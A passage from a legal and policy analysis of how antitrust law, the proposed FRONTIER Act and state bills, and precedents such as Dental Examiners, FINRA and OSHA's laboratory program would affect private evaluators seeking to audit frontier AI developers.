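A business review letter could help an evaluator. The Justice Department normally publishes the companies' request along with its answer, so an evaluator could learn how a planned accreditation system would work. The department can also get companies to change a plan it has doubts about. GSMA, for example, rewrote its voting rules while under investigation. Guidance could also help if it warned developers against jointly enforcing a test. The evaluator could still sue whether the department issued a letter or guidance.

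Under the bill, an evaluator could still sue developers for boycotting it, but the exemption for sharing information would make the boycott harder to prove. Suppose one developer warns two others that an evaluator has exposed an unreleased model to theft, and all three cancel their contracts within a month. The warning would probably be exempt. Boycotts would remain illegal, so the evaluator could still win if it found a later email in which the three promised one another to cancel. Without that email, the developers could say that they had shared a lawful warning and that each had made its own decision.

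The exemption for joint limits on testing is more dangerous. Suppose the same developers notify the Justice Department that, to prevent theft, they will let only evaluators with an accredited security facility test unreleased models. An evaluator they refuse to accredit then sues. Under current law, it could argue that supervised testing at the developers' offices would be just as secure and harm competition less. Under the bill, the developers would have a complete defense if they proved that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. They would not have to show that they chose the least harmful method.

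That burden of proof protects the evaluator. The bill defines an exclusive purpose as one where no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves any other aim, so emails showing that the developers also wanted to get rid of a critic should defeat the defense. A judge might also decide that Congress meant to let companies postpone dangerous experiments, not choose who may test their products. Courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly, but an evaluator would take a considerable risk by relying on that.

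Even if the developers proved their purpose, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the restriction, and would have to show that the restriction was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. An evaluator may have useful evidence of this, since a group of developers that shuts out skilled testers may miss serious vulnerabilities. But the evaluator would have to persuade the attorney general to sue, and a court order would not compensate it for its losses.

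Congress could remove most of this danger by applying the boycott clause to both exemptions, or by deleting "testing, or evaluation" from the second. After either change, developers could still act together to delay a dangerous model, and an evaluator they had jointly refused to hire could still sue them.

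## Laws under which government approves private evaluators

Congress or a state legislature could transfer the power to approve evaluators from developers to a public official. An evaluator refused by the official would have no ordinary boycott case, because the refusal would not be an agreement among competitors. It would have to challenge the official's decision, as it would a refusal by NIST, and could normally win a new decision but not triple damages.

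### The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules of this kind. The July text would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license to assess their safety practices. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so IVOs would have few customers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits to be mandatory for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

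A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licenses. Each applicant would submit a plan that describes its benchmarks and methods, how it would have developers correct problems, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To approve the application, the Under Secretary must find two things:

- The applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry.
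- Every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This criterion is poorly suited to judging an evaluator's plan, because a test can reveal a danger without removing it, and there is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as new medicines against a small chance of disaster. Until regulations make the criterion more specific, an official could use it to refuse almost any evaluator. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write those regulations and would have to take public comments.

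The vagueness also helps newcomers, because an evaluator with an unusual test could propose it in its own plan without needing a committee of developers to put it in a standard. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, likes that licensed verifiers would compete and could improve their methods.

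The conflict-of-interest rules would require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue, and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The bill leaves the hardest question, how much money an IVO may take from developers, to the regulations. Developers would choose their IVOs and presumably pay them, so independence cannot mean earning nothing from the industry. But a strict regulation could disqualify the testing company in the Standards Authority example, which earned 80 percent of its revenue from three developers.

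If the Commerce Department suspends a developer's model, the bill gives the developer an expedited hearing and lets it seek review in a federal court in Washington. The bill has no comparable procedure for an evaluator that is refused approval. The evaluator would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the agency to briefly explain a refusal. A judge could check the Under Secretary's reasons against the findings in the statute, so the evaluator would be in a stronger position than an applicant to NIST's consortium, where the agency has wide discretion.

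An IVO could also lose its license, for example if it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe. In the last case, it could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them. This gives an IVO a reason to report problems in writing, even to a customer that might replace it.

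### What a license would be worth

The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to license a second. If only two firms had licenses by the deadline, every covered developer would have to choose between them, and both could charge high prices. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

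A license would also protect an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An unlicensed evaluator would not have this protection, so it might pay more for insurance.

An evaluator without a license could still find work in two ways. An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who must meet the same rules on conflicts and qualifications but do not seem to need a license. This would suit a small firm that only tests for biological risks, though it would depend on a competitor for the work. The bill also requires a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. This requirement also covers somewhat smaller developers. The auditor needs relevant experience but no license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other,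 and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

A license makes an evaluator eligible, but no developer has to hire that evaluator. The July text contains no antitrust exemption, so if the largest developers agreed never to hire a particular IVO, that IVO could sue them under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The developers would have trouble arguing that the IVO was incompetent or too close to the industry, because a federal official would already have found the opposite.

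### The status of the federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits and verification. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that the revision would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but that the full text was not yet public. It is therefore unclear whether the licensing rules have changed.

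*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to do the testing. That would leave private evaluators with less work and no competition claim, because a government that does its own testing has not joined a boycott.

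Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

### California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot

In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, much of which resembles the FRONTIER Act. The original version would have had the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. An applicant would have needed a plan for certifying AI models and reducing serious risks. The attorney general would also have considered the applicant's independence from the AI industry, aided by required disclosures of its board members and donors. A rejected applicant would presumably have had to seek review in a California court.

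Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would have made designation very valuable to evaluators, but it would also have tempted developers to look for the most lenient certifier. The main protection against this was the attorney general's power to revoke a designation.

A later version of SB 813 apparently let a new state commission choose the verifiers. The bill does not appear to have become law. California's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, 2026, so the bill's supporters would need to introduce a new one.

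A bill got further in Connecticut, where the legislature passed HB 5222 in May 2026. It includes a voluntary pilot program for IVOs, and Fathom (2026) reported that an earlier bill, SB 5, contained similar language. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, but it is unclear whether he signed HB 5222. Under the pilot, the state sets safety goals, and the IVOs it authorizes develop technical criteria and check whether AI products meet them. A product that passes receives a seal of approval, and its developer can use the result as evidence in a lawsuit.

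An evaluator without Connecticut's authorization could still sell its tests, but those tests would not lead to the seal. The harm to the evaluator would depend on how much customers and courts came to value the seal. Because the program is voluntary, it might have remained lawful even under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which barred states only from imposing new obligations on developers.

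### Dental Examiners: when a state board loses its immunity

Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal antitrust law has not applied to a state's own decisions to restrict competition. A state could therefore license AI auditors without violating the Sherman Act. But legislatures often give licensing decisions to boards of people who work in the industry, and in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) the Supreme Court decided whether such a board shares the state's immunity.

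Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by the state's other dentists. Many dentists earned money by whitening teeth, and in about 2003 non-dentists began to offer the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters on its official letterhead telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. It also wrote to shopping malls that rented space to the whitening businesses. The businesses left the market, and the FTC found that the board had broken the law.

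Justice Kennedy, writing for six justices, rejected the board's claim of immunity. A board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly chosen to displace competition and actively supervises what the board does. North Carolina had prohibited the unlicensed practice of dentistry, but its statute did not mention whitening, and no state official had reviewed the letters.

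Kennedy also wrote that the supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a market participant. It is not enough that an official could have stepped in. Justice Alito argued in dissent that the board's status as a state agency should have settled the matter, and that courts would struggle to say how many members it takes to control a board.

Suppose a state creates a seven-member board to license AI auditors, with four members from established audit firms, two from developers and one professor. The board refuses a new firm that charges half the usual price. The four auditors compete with the applicant and hold a majority, so the board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. An official in the attorney general's office could provide that supervision by reading the application, judging the board's reasons and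 reversing the refusal if the reasons were poor. If the official only confirmed that the board had held a proper vote, the refusal would be open to an antitrust suit.

The result is less certain if four members come from developers and two from audit firms. Developers buy audits, while the dentists sold the service they wanted to keep others from selling. FTC staff guidance from 2015 counts a member as an active market participant if the board licenses that person or regulates a service the person provides. A developer's employee might meet neither condition, unless the board also regulated developers or the employer sold testing services. The two auditors could still control the board without a majority, for example if they could veto its decisions or the other members always deferred to them.

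Kennedy worried that people with private interests would use a state's power for their own benefit. A developer that wants lenient auditors has such an interest even if it doesn't sell audits, so a court that looked only at who sells audits would miss much of the danger.

A board without immunity would still have the usual defenses, and the applicant would have to prove harm to competition. The FTC had asked only for an order to stop the dentists' conduct, and Kennedy did not decide whether board members might be immune from damages. A state could avoid most of these questions by appointing officials and academics with no stake in the market.

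State-action immunity has no role in a federal program, but the FRONTIER Act raises a similar concern. Its regulations must provide for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licenses, and the July text does not exclude developers or existing IVOs from these panels. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership on many such panels, would probably apply. If the Under Secretary adopted the recommendations of a panel of established IVOs without independent review, a refused applicant could argue that the Under Secretary had not made the findings the statute requires.

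### Silver and FINRA: what government supervision adds

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator on which Hassabis modeled his proposal, works under government supervision that the planned Standards Authority would lack. *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the case about the disconnected telephone lines, shows why this supervision matters in antitrust law.

Justice Goldberg wrote that in an ordinary industry, the exchange's order to cut off Harold Silver's firms would have been a per se unlawful boycott. The securities statute could excuse joint action only as far as necessary to make the statute work, and refusing Silver a hearing was not necessary.

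At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power to review how the exchange applied its rules in a particular case, so Silver could challenge the order only in an antitrust court.

In 1975, Congress greatly strengthened the SEC's supervision, and the Supreme Court held in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had direct authority over them. FINRA, formed in 2007, works under this system. The table compares FINRA with a private AI authority that has no such statute.

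| | FINRA | Private AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | The SEC must approve most of them, usually after public comment, and they may not burden competition unnecessarily | Members can adopt rules by themselves |
| **Board** | Must include people from outside the brokerage industry | Members decide |
| **Refused applicant** | Gets specific reasons and can appeal to the SEC, then to a federal appeals court | Has only the rights in the authority's own rules or contracts |
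| **Antitrust suits** | Courts may block them where SEC supervision covers the conduct | Ordinary antitrust law applies |

On appeal, the SEC checks whether FINRA's stated grounds for a refusal are true and whether FINRA applied its rules properly, and it can order FINRA to admit the applicant. Such an appeal would have greatly helped the testing company that received a one-sentence refusal from the Authority. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, antitrust law alone would not give the company a hearing.

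An evaluator under a FINRA-style system might lose its antitrust claim, but a regulator could order the private body to admit it. For a small firm this is probably a good trade, because such an order is more useful than a distant chance of damages. NSS Labs spent almost 15 months in court without reaching the stage of examining evidence. The trade would be bad if the regulator routinely approved whatever the private body did.

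The Constitution may also require government supervision once a private body's approval becomes compulsory. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought the brokerage was likely to succeed in arguing that a private organization cannot force a firm out of an industry without government review. If Congress required developers to use auditors accredited by the Authority, it would probably have to let an agency review the Authority's refusals to accredit.

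### How OSHA opened product testing to new laboratories

The US government has already had to open a testing market in which its own rules favored two laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety rules, required employers to use approved versions of many products, such as electrical equipment. Its rules from the 1970s named Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual as acceptable sources of approval. Some of these rules also allowed approval by other nationally recognized laboratories, but OSHA had no working procedure for recognizing one, so a manufacturer that hired a different laboratory could not be sure that an inspector would accept the result.

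One of those competitors, MET Electrical Testing Company of Baltimore, sued. OSHA proposed a new system in 1984 and published the final rule in the Federal Register on April 12, 1988. The rule replaced the references to the two laboratories with a general category, the nationally recognized testing laboratory, and set out what a laboratory needs to join it:

- It has the staff, equipment and quality controls for the tests it wants to perform.
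- Where the test standard calls for it, it inspects factories and controls the use of its mark.
- It is completely independent of the manufacturers and vendors of the products it tests, and of the employers that must use them.
- It has fair procedures for reporting its findings and handling complaints.

OSHA publishes its preliminary finding on each application and takes comments before it decides. If the finding is negative, OSHA must tell the laboratory which requirements it failed to meet, and the laboratory can revise its application or ask for a decision on the original one. Recognition covers particular test standards and lasts five years, after which the laboratory can renew it.

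The rule recognized UL and Factory Mutual for five years, so they could keep working while OSHA examined them. After that, they needed OSHA's approval like any other laboratory. MET obtained recognition in May 1989, less than a year after the rule took effect, and about 20 laboratories now have it.

UL at first kept an advantage over the newcomers that the government had approved. Many buyers and local inspectors knew UL's mark and preferred it. UL had also written many of the standards that its competitors had to test against, so it knew those standards best and could influence their revision. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be freer than UL's competitors were, because it could propose its own methods.

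The program also shows that evaluators can take the industry's money and still be independent. Manufacturers pay these laboratories to test their products but may not own or control the laboratories. The Under Secretary could adopt a similar rule for IVOs and also limit the share of revenue an IVO may receive from any one developer, since an AI evaluator with three customers depends on each of them more than a laboratory with thousands does.

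OSHA's treatment of UL and Factory Mutual would also suit a new AI program. Developers are due to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, so a few firms will probably already be doing the work by the time any later law passes. Congress could recognize those firms for two years to avoid a shortage, then require them to apply under the same published criteria as new evaluators.
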